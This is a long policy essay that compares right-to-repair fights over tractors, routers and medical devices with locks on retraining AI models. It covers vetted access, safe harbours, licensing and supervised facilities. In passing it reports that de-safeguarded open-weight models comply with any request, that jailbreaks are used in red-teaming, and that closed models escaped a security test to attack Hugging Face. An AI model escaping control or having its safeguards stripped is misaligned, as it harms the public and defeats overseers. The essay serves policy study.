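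Linksys, a competitor, showed that a narrower lock was possible. On a line of routers popular with people who install their own firmware, it stored the radio settings in a separate part of memory that replacement firmware couldn't change, while owners could alter everything else. This took extra work by Linksys and its chip supplier, but it met the FCC's requirement without blocking security updates.

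The FCC settled a case against TP-Link on August 1, 2016. Some of the company's routers had let users raise the transmission power above the approved level by changing a country setting, in a different frequency band from the one the radar uses. TP-Link had built that setting into its own firmware, so independent software did not cause the violation. The company paid $200,000 for failing to control the radio. In the same agreement, it committed to work with chip makers and open-source developers so that customers could again install third-party firmware, which its overly broad lock had blocked.

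### Real dangers, but often from a different act

Manufacturers could point to a real danger in each of these disputes. The evidence was strongest for routers, where investigators had located the interfering transmitters, and weakest for medical repair, where an official inquiry found too little to support a conclusion. But the documented harm usually didn't come from what the locked-out users wanted to do. Farmers wanted to clear a fault code, whereas the half-million altered trucks belonged to people who had removed a filter.

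A manufacturer could reply that accidents are rare because the locks prevent them. That is a fair point about the Massachusetts platform, since nobody had built one and NHTSA could only reason from similar attacks. The argument is much weaker for scanners and tractors. Independent companies had serviced medical devices for decades before the exemption, either using passwords from the manufacturers or not needing any. If their repairs were markedly worse than the manufacturers', hospitals and insurers would have had the opportunity and the incentive to notice.

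The EPA, NHTSA and the FCC each began by favouring a broad restriction but, after looking more closely, accepted access for ordinary users with a limit on the dangerous part. This change took the EPA eight years and NHTSA only ten weeks.

### Where a narrower lock was possible

Bluetooth access to cars and protected radio settings on routers worked as compromises because engineers could isolate the source of danger, which was remote access in cars and one group of settings in routers. Owners did not need to control a car remotely or have a more powerful transmitter, so they lost almost nothing.

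In scanners and tractors, the functions needed for repair are harder to separate from the dangerous ones. A technician who calibrates an X-ray machine needs to change the settings that determine the dose, and could use the same tool to set them correctly or dangerously. A manufacturer could let everyone read fault logs and restrict only the functions that change settings. That would help with diagnosis, but technicians still couldn't finish many repairs. For repairs that require changing settings, the law has to address the results. The FDA can hold a remanufacturer to a manufacturer's duties, and the EPA can fine someone who returns a tractor to the field without its emissions controls.

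That approach depends on someone detecting and correcting the violation before it does too much damage. A hospital can test a scanner's dose before the next patient arrives, and an inspector can find a missing filter or an overpowered transmitter. The harm from any one machine is also usually local. Where a single failure could affect many people at once, as with an attack on thousands of cars, NHTSA insisted on prevention, but it still found a way to let mechanics work on the cars.

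### Money made from the lock

Each lock sent customers towards the manufacturer or its dealers. Device manufacturers sell service contracts, Deere's dealers earn money from repairs and parts, and franchised car dealers compete with the garages that wanted the data. In court, the device manufacturers listed lost repair revenue among the harms they wanted copyright law to prevent. In *FTC reaches settlement with Deere in 'right to repair' suit*, Hansen (2026) likewise describes the farmers' aim as avoiding expensive repairs by company-certified technicians.

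A danger can be real even if the manufacturer citing it profits from the lock, but the manufacturer is a poor judge of how much the lock should cover, because a broader lock earns it more money. The same caution applies to independent repairers, who gain from playing down the danger, and to the trade lawyers on both sides who supply much of the public account. The FDA, which sold neither scanners nor repairs, gave the most balanced assessment in the medical dispute, though it had incomplete data and no power over the exemption.

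TP-Link had much less to gain, since hardly anyone pays a manufacturer to repair a home router. It blocked all independent firmware to satisfy a regulator, because that was simpler than locking only the radio settings. A manufacturer can therefore make a lock too broad even when it earns nothing from it, if it faces a penalty under safety rules for letting in dangerous users but none for shutting out harmless ones.

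## Whether the case for repair carries over to AI models

People who want to retrain AI models can borrow the argument that owners and independent technicians made for repair. It rests on five premises:

1. *Ownership.* The user owns the product.
2. *Lawful use.* The user wants to do something lawful with it.
3. *Contained risk.* If the work goes wrong, most of the harm falls on the user.
4. *Commercial motive.* The maker profits from the lock, which is a reason to doubt its warnings.
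5. *Narrower protection.* A less restrictive measure would protect the public about as well.

When all five are true, a lock costs the owner money and mainly protects the maker's income. They are mostly true for a clinic that retrains a downloaded model to write referral letters. They apply much less well to a laboratory that wants virus knowledge the developer has withheld.

### Owning a copy

The digital-rights group EFF asks whether a tractor or wheelchair you bought is really yours if you can't get the information or parts to fix or modify it. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) connects this idea of ownership to property law, where the right to take apart your own device goes with the rights to use, sell and destroy it.

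The premise that people own what they want to repair is already weaker for software. US copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program make the further copies needed to run it, but courts have held that someone who licenses the program doesn't own their copy. Companies license most software, so a farmer may own a tractor but not the copy of the software that runs on it.

The case for repair is even harder to apply to AI models. Customers of a hosted model have nothing to repair, because they pay for answers and never receive the model. People who download an open-weight model have a complete copy, but usually under a licence and often for free, so they can't complain that the developer sold them the model but kept control of it. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) proposes a framework for changing or revoking a model's licence in clear and limited cases.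 Revocation might make a hospital stop using the model, but it wouldn't delete copies that people had already downloaded.

Lawful possession may be a better basis for the argument than ownership. The US exemption for medical device repair, for example, requires only that someone acquired the device lawfully. A hospital that downloaded a model under its licence could meet a similar condition, and it may have spent a lot of money building its systems around that model.

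Sometimes the user owns the locked device, and the AI model is only a tool for opening it. Mandel and colleagues describe Eric Pardee, who spent months removing a reboot sequence from an Amazon tablet he owned. A current exemption from anti-circumvention law covers this kind of work. Pardee couldn't get the help he needed from Claude, so he switched to three Chinese open-weight models and succeeded. Owning the tablet gave him a good argument against Amazon's lock but no right to Claude's help, just as owning a car doesn't oblige a mechanic to work on it. Still, the lack of help from Claude delayed his work without preventing it.

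Mandel and colleagues outline four legal responses without endorsing any. One would tie the right to reverse engineer a product to ownership of the device. This would help Pardee but not customers of hosted models, and courts would have to decide whether downloading a file makes someone its owner.

### Repair and added abilities

Most of what users want to do with models is lawful, but much of it isn't repair. If the law defined repair as restoring the original condition, roughly as the medical device exemption does, a clinic could restore refusals that its own fine-tuning had damaged. It probably couldn't remove refusals the developer intended, and teaching the model new virology would be closer to an upgrade, like fitting a scanner with a stronger X-ray source. A right to repair this narrow would leave most locks in place.

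Proponents of a right to repair AI want something broader. In *Your right to repair AI systems* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, started from farmers' fight to repair their own tractors. She proposed that everyone should be able to report problems, patch AI systems or even retrain them for their own uses. A company can accept reports without unlocking anything, and it can let users fix many faults with a filter or a corrected source document without releasing the weights. Retraining is the part of the proposal that conflicts with tamper resistance.

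Other proposals use the idea more loosely. A panel by Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues, *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, asked what it would mean to repair relationships of trust between people and algorithms. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes giving communities as well as individuals authority to reshape AI systems through local assemblies, public audits and shared control of data. A community might use that authority to loosen or tighten a model's restrictions, so the proposal is more about who sets the restrictions than about whether they should be loosened.

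The wider right to modify is a serious claim, since owners of routers and cars have long improved their machines as well as repaired them. But modifications are harder to check than repairs. A regulator can compare a repaired scanner with its specification, whereas nobody has written a specification for everything a retrained model should and shouldn't be able to do.

### One altered copy can serve everyone

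Repair has never fully met the condition that the user bears the risk, because a badly calibrated medical scanner harms patients. But one bad repair usually does limited damage.

An altered AI model can harm people who never used it, on a much larger scale than a repaired product can. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This material harms children, and the person who modified the model may be impossible to find.

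Modifications to ordinary devices can spread too. Mandel and colleagues note that OpenWrt, independent router software, supports nearly 2,300 devices, and that once one expert had worked out how to support a device, its other owners could benefit. Those owners still needed a router, though. With some products, each owner also has to start again. When the maker of a Bluetooth energy meter went bankrupt, Kacper Grabowski used Claude to restore his own meter, but he couldn't produce a tool to unlock them all because each meter has a unique key.

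When someone modifies a downloadable model, the modified file is the whole product. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. They acknowledge that ordinary users can download a copy that a more capable group has altered. This concession carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped write the framework.

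A developer can't recall altered copies of its model the way a carmaker recalls cars, because it doesn't know who holds them, and the holders don't have to install a corrected version. Legal responsibility is also unclear. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether a company would be negligent if its open-weight model later enabled a large attack.

These differences don't apply equally to every modification. If the clinic publishes a model that writes bad referral letters, other clinics can ignore it. The premise that the risk is contained fails when the altered model gives a stranger a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

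### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The argument over commercial motive became public in July 2026. Soon after the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of technology companies published a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by August 2. OpenAI and Google signed after initially staying out, but Anthropic did not sign.

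The letter says open weights let organisations keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. It also says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The break-in at Hugging Face offers some support, since Mishcon de Reya reports that the attackers were closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Waiting for demonstrated harm suits a product that a company can withdraw, but it is a weak safeguard here because the first such harm might be an epidemic.

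Three days later, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter that these models widen access, give customers more control and, in some markets, increase competition. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US AI companies from competition but would do little about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

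Amodei disagreed with the letter's claims about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

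Critics saw this as a business strategy. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who said open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy." The technology blog Techdirt (2026) argued that testing would catch a dangerous ability however a model acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would only hold back cheaper rivals without improving safety. It also warned that mandatory tests could become an expense only large companies could afford.

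The objection about distillation is partly right, because testing addresses misuse however a model was trained. But Amodei mainly offered the measure to keep authoritarian governments from catching up with American AI, and a safety test wouldn't do that. On the cost of testing, he supported exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but says AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone.

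The Next Web found another tension in Anthropic's position. When the US government restricted the company's two most powerful models in June, Anthropic objected that similar abilities were widely available from competitors. Supporters of open weights make much the same argument against restrictions on their models. The Next Web also gives the best answer to the charge of inconsistency, which is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to models it controlled, not to publish copies that anyone can alter forever.

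The other side has money at stake too. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales for chip companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing Kimi K3 could spread it to far more users than its developer, Moonshot AI, has the computing capacity to serve. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers because of demand. Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that some developers use talk of democratisation and innovation to win exemptions from regulation.

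In repair disputes, the manufacturers that warned of danger also sold repairs, which gave people reason to suspect their motives. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023), Khan described software as a new opportunity for companies to limit repair. The same suspicion applies to AI companies that sell access to closed models, but also to companies that profit from open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes the researcher Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who has a different stake and said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

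The UK government's AI Security Institute sells neither kind of model. It describes the release of weights with dangerous capabilities as a persistent and irreversible risk. It also says the delay before open models match closed ones gives defenders time to prepare, if they have access to the best closed systems. The institute's view of release supports Amodei's warning, but its point about preparation weakens the case for filters that keep defenders out of those systems.

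### Narrower protection before release

Carmakers could offer mechanics a short-range connection years after the dispute began, but an AI developer has to arrange any similar compromise before publishing the weights. *Structured access* (2022) explains that limits on use won't last if people can freely modify or reproduce the model, so the developer has to control those activities too, as it does with hosted fine-tuning.

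*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model further only as far as a risk assessment justifies. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Publishing the weights ended Z.AI's control over how the model was changed. Mandel and colleagues report that in tests by Anthropic, a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed complied with every request. The staged release gave defenders time, but it did not make the published model resistant to tampering.

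Companies can usually protect hosted models in less restrictive ways, though a company may not offer these options and they don't suit every user. The developer of a downloadable model can leave out a dangerous capability and publish the rest. If it publishes everything, its only protection is the weights' limited resistance to tampering.

### How to weigh a lock

The premises help to identify easy cases, but many users will satisfy some and fail others. A developer or regulator can then compare three choices: no lock, a lock for everyone, and a lock with exemptions. The comparison starts with the harm that the lock would prevent in a year:

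B = N × D × b × (1 − s)

Here N is the expected number of serious incidents a year if the model had no lock, and D is the average harm from each. The lock would stop a share b of those incidents from happening with this model. Some of the attackers it stopped would succeed with a different model, and s is their share. Taking no lock as zero, the net values of the other two choices are:

lock for everyone = B − V

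lock with exemptions = (1 − l) × B − (1 − e) × V − C

V is the value that legitimate users lose because of the lock, including harm from attacks that defenders fail to stop, and e is the share of those users whom an exemption would serve, assuming that each loses about the same amount. Leakage, l, is the share of the lock's protection that disappears because exempt users misuse their access or let others have it. C is the cost of running the exemption.

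The share s is easy to overlook. OpenAI considered substitutes before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model's dangerous abilities with those of existing models, including three Chinese open-weight ones. The researchers tested those three without the malicious fine-tuning that an attacker could apply, so they may have underestimated how dangerous those models could be.

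Substitutes also improve with time. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A lock on a new model's hacking ability might therefore prevent a lot of misuse in its first month but little a year later. These findings don't show that the same timetable applies to biology. Casper and colleagues also regard the extra risk from open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

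A developer acting alone can also reach a misleading answer. Tse and colleagues warn that if each company compares its model only with those already available, every release may add little risk while the total keeps rising. A rule covering all leading developers would leave attackers with fewer substitutes, so a model's tamper resistance would prevent more harm than if only one developer adopted it.

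### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to lock the virology knowledge in a new model. All the figures here are invented to show how the calculation works, and none is an estimate of a real risk:

- Without a lock, the model would have a 2% chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $10 billion of harm.
- The lock would stop half of such attacks from happening with this model.
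- Of the attackers it stopped, 60% would succeed with another model.
- The lock would cost 1,000 legitimate laboratories $30,000 each per year.
- An exemption would serve 600 of them, cost $2 million a year to run, and leak 10% of the protection.

The expected harm without a lock is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The lock prevents half of that harm from being done with this model, and 40% of the attackers it stops have no workable substitute, so its benefit, B, is $40 million. Legitimate users lose $30 million, so the lock's net benefit is $10 million.

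The exemption lowers the value of the protection to $36 million but also reduces the laboratories' losses to $12 million. After the $2 million running cost, the net benefit is $22 million. The lock with exemptions is the best choice on these figures.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year, compared with no lock.

| Choice | Original figures | 90% of stopped attackers find a substitute | An attack causes $100 billion of harm | Leakage is 45% |
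|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | **0** | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Lock for everyone | +10 | −20 | **+370** | **+10** |
| Lock with exemptions | **+22** | −5 | +346 | +8 |

Whether any lock is worthwhile depends on how many of the attackers it stops can succeed with another model. With the other original figures unchanged, having no lock becomes the best choice once that share exceeds about 84%. Above that level, a lock would burden legitimate laboratories while providing hardly any protection.

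Whether to grant an exemption depends on leakage. In the original example, the exemption is better than locking the model for all users only if leakage stays below 40%. If an attack would cause ten times as much harm, the limit falls to 4%, because even a small loss of protection then outweighs the exemption's benefit. People who expect a catastrophe can therefore reasonably oppose an exemption that would be sensible for a lesser danger, even if they agree about how much it would help laboratories.

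The 45% figure shows how easily a downloadable module could exceed these limits. Suppose the developer sends it as a file to the 600 exempt laboratories, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting it escape. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy escapes is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

One published copy could serve every later attacker, so the calculation treats a leak as the loss of the whole year's protection. This overstates the first year's loss if the leak comes late, but omits the harm in later years. On a hosted service, a dishonest customer could misuse an account without giving everyone else the module, so the risk of a leak could be much lower. But some of the 600 laboratories might be unable to use a hosted service, so the exemption would serve a smaller share of them.

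The numbers for a real lock would be uncertain, especially N and D, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to estimate them from. Others are easier to investigate: testers can check whether available models already provide the same help, and laboratories can document the projects they abandoned. Where the locked behaviour isn't dangerous, as with the political refusals that Perplexity removed from DeepSeek R1, B is close to zero and the estimate of leakage makes no difference.

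The same terms help explain the dispute between Amodei and the letter's signatories. The signatories stress V, because defenders lose valuable tools when a company or government restricts access. Amodei stresses B, especially in biology, where he thinks an attacker could do enormous damage before defenders respond. Both could be right, but about different capabilities. A model's security skills may be widely available elsewhere and useful to thousands of defenders, while its most dangerous virology may be rare and useful to relatively few laboratories. In that case, a developer could leave the security skills unlocked and withhold the virology.

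## Forms an exemption for model users could take

A developer that withholds dangerous virology capabilities still needs a way to let the right laboratories use them. Companies already offer some users vetted access, which means checking their identity and purpose and then giving them capabilities withheld from others. A company can also promise not to punish good-faith researchers, and a government can license users. Users could retrain a model inside a supervised facility without taking the weights out. Lawmakers can also let anyone modify a model and hold them responsible for the result.

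These forms would treat the hospital virologist and the unaffiliated security researcher very differently. Suppose the virologist wants to fine-tune a model to interpret mutations in patients' virus samples, while the researcher mostly needs a model that doesn't refuse requests to find software flaws and, sometimes, to write exploits for them.

### Vetted access by the developer

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its strongest cybersecurity model before attackers had anything similar. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), it began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft and Google. In June Anthropic added 150 more, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it didn't yet have safeguards robust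 enough to offer such a model more widely.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader route, with three levels of access to the company's most capable models and with filters that block less security work. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
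| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

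Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie. A security testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. It also has to run background checks and control the devices its staff use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation with the US government. Glasswing members move into this level without applying again.

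OpenAI runs a similar scheme, described in its mid-2026 *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Approved users got GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for work such as authorised attacks. Individuals can apply, but OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours people who are already well known. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for the wider programme, that its checks won't prevent all misuse.

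Neither company's rules for these programmes provide for fine-tuning. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialised model, but OpenAI decided how to specialise it. Vetted users therefore get fewer refusals, but the developer still makes every decision about the weights.

### What the two users would get

The researcher could get Defense Access within days. It covers malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real, but Anthropic reserves exploit development for organisations. To qualify as a small firm, the researcher might have to form a company, wait a year and hire a second certified tester.

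An individual can also fail a check without learning why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant describes passing the identity check run by the contractor Persona and still getting a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff told them the case couldn't be escalated. The applicant reported that Anthropic had approved them immediately. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it shows how little an applicant can do when there is no way to correct an error.

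The virologist would have to apply through the hospital. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to organisations and lists clinical work, public health and diagnostics among the approved uses. The hospital must have controls against misuse by its own staff, name someone to oversee them, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also pay if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. A large teaching hospital may already have the staff for this, but a small one may not.

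OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an older scheme, open only to selected institutions with service agreements. The scheme's models still refuse anything associated with weapons. Anthropic's equivalent started in September 2026 with US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply to use that model, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the general public. The cybersecurity programme wouldn't help the virologist, because approval there leaves the biology filters in place.

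If approved, the virologist could ask detailed questions about viral mutations. That might be enough, since a strong general model may interpret a mutation well without further training. If the work depends on patterns in the hospital's own samples, the virologist would still need to retrain a model elsewhere.

### Losing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and OpenAI can end a hospital's biology access without a refund. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days with better evidence. Anthropic mentions appeals in its guidance on identity checks, but its rules for the cybersecurity programme include no procedure for appealing against a refusal or withdrawal.

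A careful applicant can also be refused for reasons outside their control. Anthropic considers whether the authorities where an organisation operates could force it to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These worries about leakage are reasonable, but they mean that two equally competent researchers can get different answers because of where they live or whom they work for.

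Governments can cut off vetted users too. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, The Next Web reports. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter protesting that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. A hospital that relied on either model would have lost it during the shutdown, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

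Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a related problem. Access to the best models now gives security companies a competitive advantage, so an AI developer that chooses who gets access also influences which companies succeed.

Vetting doesn't establish what someone intends, either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. These scientists might well have passed a credential check. Anthropic could stop them because it ran the model and could see what they were doing, which is the main security advantage of this form over handing out a file.

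That monitoring reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. A planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control while automated monitoring continues. Until it is available, a hospital may have to remove patients' details before using the model, and a team investigating a break-in may have to send stolen passwords to another company. Mishcon de Reya considers local open models the only reliable option for some authorised attacks, but it still favours tiered access with real accountability over unrestricted models or a service that a company can downgrade without notice.

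### A safe harbour for good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend a researcher's account for the same work.

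The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company that sees thousands of dangerous prompts can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker. The paper suggests letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers in advance, and giving people who lose an account a transparent way to appeal. It also argues that company-run access programmes are a poor substitute. They reach a limited range of researchers and aren't independent of the company, which can choose testers unlikely to embarrass it.

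Companies have adopted the legal promise more readily than the technical one. Several already had such policies for ordinary security research, and OpenAI's also covered academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording for companies to adopt. A company that uses it treats good-faith AI testing as authorised, agrees not to sue, and partly waives terms of service that would forbid the testing. The wording covers only systems the company controls.

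Companies also invite outsiders, on stricter terms, to attack their models. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that defeated GPT-5's biology safeguards on a set of ten questions. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the contest was closer to vetted access than to a safe harbour.

A safe harbour generally protects research on the model itself, but not other work that uses the model. The security researcher could jailbreak a chatbot to show that its filters are weak, then report the method. The safe harbour would not cover using the same jailbreak to write an exploit for a web browser, even if the researcher had permission to test the browser. It would not help the virologist at all, because a promise not to sue doesn't add missing knowledge to the weights or reopen a fine-tuning service.

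The developer of a downloadable model could promise not to enforce its licence against people who remove safeguards for research. This would help safety researchers whose universities' lawyers worry about breaching the licence. The developer would lose little protection, since it has no user accounts to suspend and attackers ignore licences.

This form is weak because it binds only the company that makes the promise. It doesn't stop a prosecutor or another company from acting, although the US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring computer-misuse charges over good-faith security research. The company can also dispute whether the work was done in good faith, unless it has agreed to let someone independent decide.

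### The UK's power to authorise testers

Some tests of AI models are crimes unless the state permits them. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply an AI tool made or adapted for generating child sexual abuse images. That can include an ordinary open-weight image model that someone has fine-tuned for the purpose. A charity could also break the law by testing whether a model can produce such images, or by studying one that criminals have altered.

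Ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the government press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess child sexual abuse image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing crime by finding out what the generators can do. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences.

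The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but ministers have to use the power before anyone is authorised to test. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain parts of the Act took effect on June 29. Before it starts testing, a charity therefore needs to check that the power is in force and that it has its own permission.

This is the closest official precedent for an exemption from a ban on adapting models. The case is unusual because possessing the altered model is itself illegal and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to have one. Parliament could therefore forbid everyone and name a few exceptions. A general ban on retraining models in virology would affect many more legitimate users, so listing the exceptions individually would take much longer.

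### Licences for pathogens and drugs

Governments have long regulated materials that both researchers and criminals want. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep one of the most dangerous pathogens must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. Inspectors examine its security and safety, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Approvals last up to three years. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release, and it can appeal in writing if it loses its registration.

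A hospital laboratory doesn't need to register just because a dangerous organism turns up in a patient's sample. The rules exempt diagnostic work if the laboratory secures the sample, reports what it found, and transfers or destroys the sample, normally within seven days of identifying the organism. This spares thousands of hospitals from applying for a licence they might never use. A similar rule for models could let the virologist use a withheld capability for a particular outbreak, on condition of reporting the use. But an inspector can't verify that a hospital has deleted every copy of a file, so the rule would work much better for a hosted model than for a downloaded one.

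Under US drug law, two agencies decide who can do research on the most restricted drugs, such as heroin and LSD. The health department judges whether the scientist is qualified and the study has merit, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) judges whether the drugs might be stolen or sold. Approved scientists have to renew their registration every year. If the DEA wants to refuse or revoke a registration, the scientist can ask for a hearing, but the DEA can suspend it immediately when there is an imminent danger.

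These protections cause delays. Nora Volkow, then head of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration to study such drugs. A year's wait would be tolerable for a long study of a known virus, but an epidemic could be over by then, and several generations of AI models would have been released.

Licences don't remove the risk from insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had access to anthrax through his job at an army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins died before any trial. The government tightened its checks on individuals after the attacks, but these checks can only find warning signs that already exist.

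Licensing systems are designed for applicants with an institution, a secure building and a responsible official, so they would suit a hospital virologist fairly well and an unaffiliated researcher badly. The UK power is for organisations, and someone working at home would struggle to pass an inspection meant for a laboratory.

A licence also matters only if users can't lawfully get the same thing without one. Anyone can download an ordinary open-weight model and train it on public virology papers. A licensing system would therefore have little effect until developers withheld the capability or lawmakers restricted possession of models that had it.

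### Retraining a model in a supervised facility

A supervised facility would serve people who need to change a model that is too dangerous to hand over. For the virologist, it might work like this:

1. The hospital removes patients' names from its virus data and sends it in with a training program.
2. Staff check that the data and program match an approved project.
3. The facility fine-tunes the model on machines with no direct connection to the internet.
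4. The virologist tests the result through a controlled connection, and the facility checks what leaves.
5. When the project ends, the facility deletes the altered weights or keeps running them for the hospital.

The closest working examples each provide part of this. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on patient records, lets scientists write their analysis code using made-up data. It then runs the code on real records, and staff check the results before releasing them, so the scientists never handle the records themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, lets scientists inspect and alter the internal activity of large models that run on its machines. It hosts open-weight models, so its purpose is to provide computing power, not to keep the weights secret.

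Anthropic's Claude Security product uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of security flaws and suggested patches. The customer can't alter the model or give it other instructions. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs such as these. A vaccine team could use a similar product for a routine task, but not for research in which each question depends on the previous answer.

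A facility could protect a large model well by limiting how much data can leave. If a model takes up 500 gigabytes and each project can export one megabyte a day, or roughly 170,000 words of plain text, smuggling out the whole model would take about 1,370 years. Anthropic limits outgoing data from its own systems for the same reason. But a capability module of 100 megabytes could leave in 100 days, and a small fine-tuning add-on sooner, although such small files are useless by themselves if the rest of the model is secret.

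Data limits don't stop someone from learning a dangerous method and writing it down, or from using a long series of answers to train another model. An expert would have to review sensitive outputs, and a suspicious reviewer could delay legitimate work. Privacy is also harder to protect, because the hospital has to trust the facility with its data while the facility has to keep the weights from the hospital. Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it, which would reduce how much each institution has to trust the other's staff.

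The virologist would benefit most from this form, because it is the only one that both controls a withheld capability and allows retraining. The security researcher could test exploits there on isolated copies of software, but would still have to persuade someone to let them in. Someone with a modest question would do better to use an open-weight model at home than to wait for a place. Safety researchers who need to examine how training changes a large model would have a stronger reason to go.

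A national facility would also need money for processors, guards and reviewers. Using one with free places could be cheaper for a small hospital than buying its own machines. A facility that charged users the full cost might serve only universities and drug companies, which already have the best chance of passing a developer's checks.

### Responsibility for modified models in the EU

The European Union generally lets people modify a general-purpose AI model without permission, but if they change it enough, they take on some of its developer's legal duties. Under the EU AI Act, developers of these models must document them, summarise their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce serious dangers.

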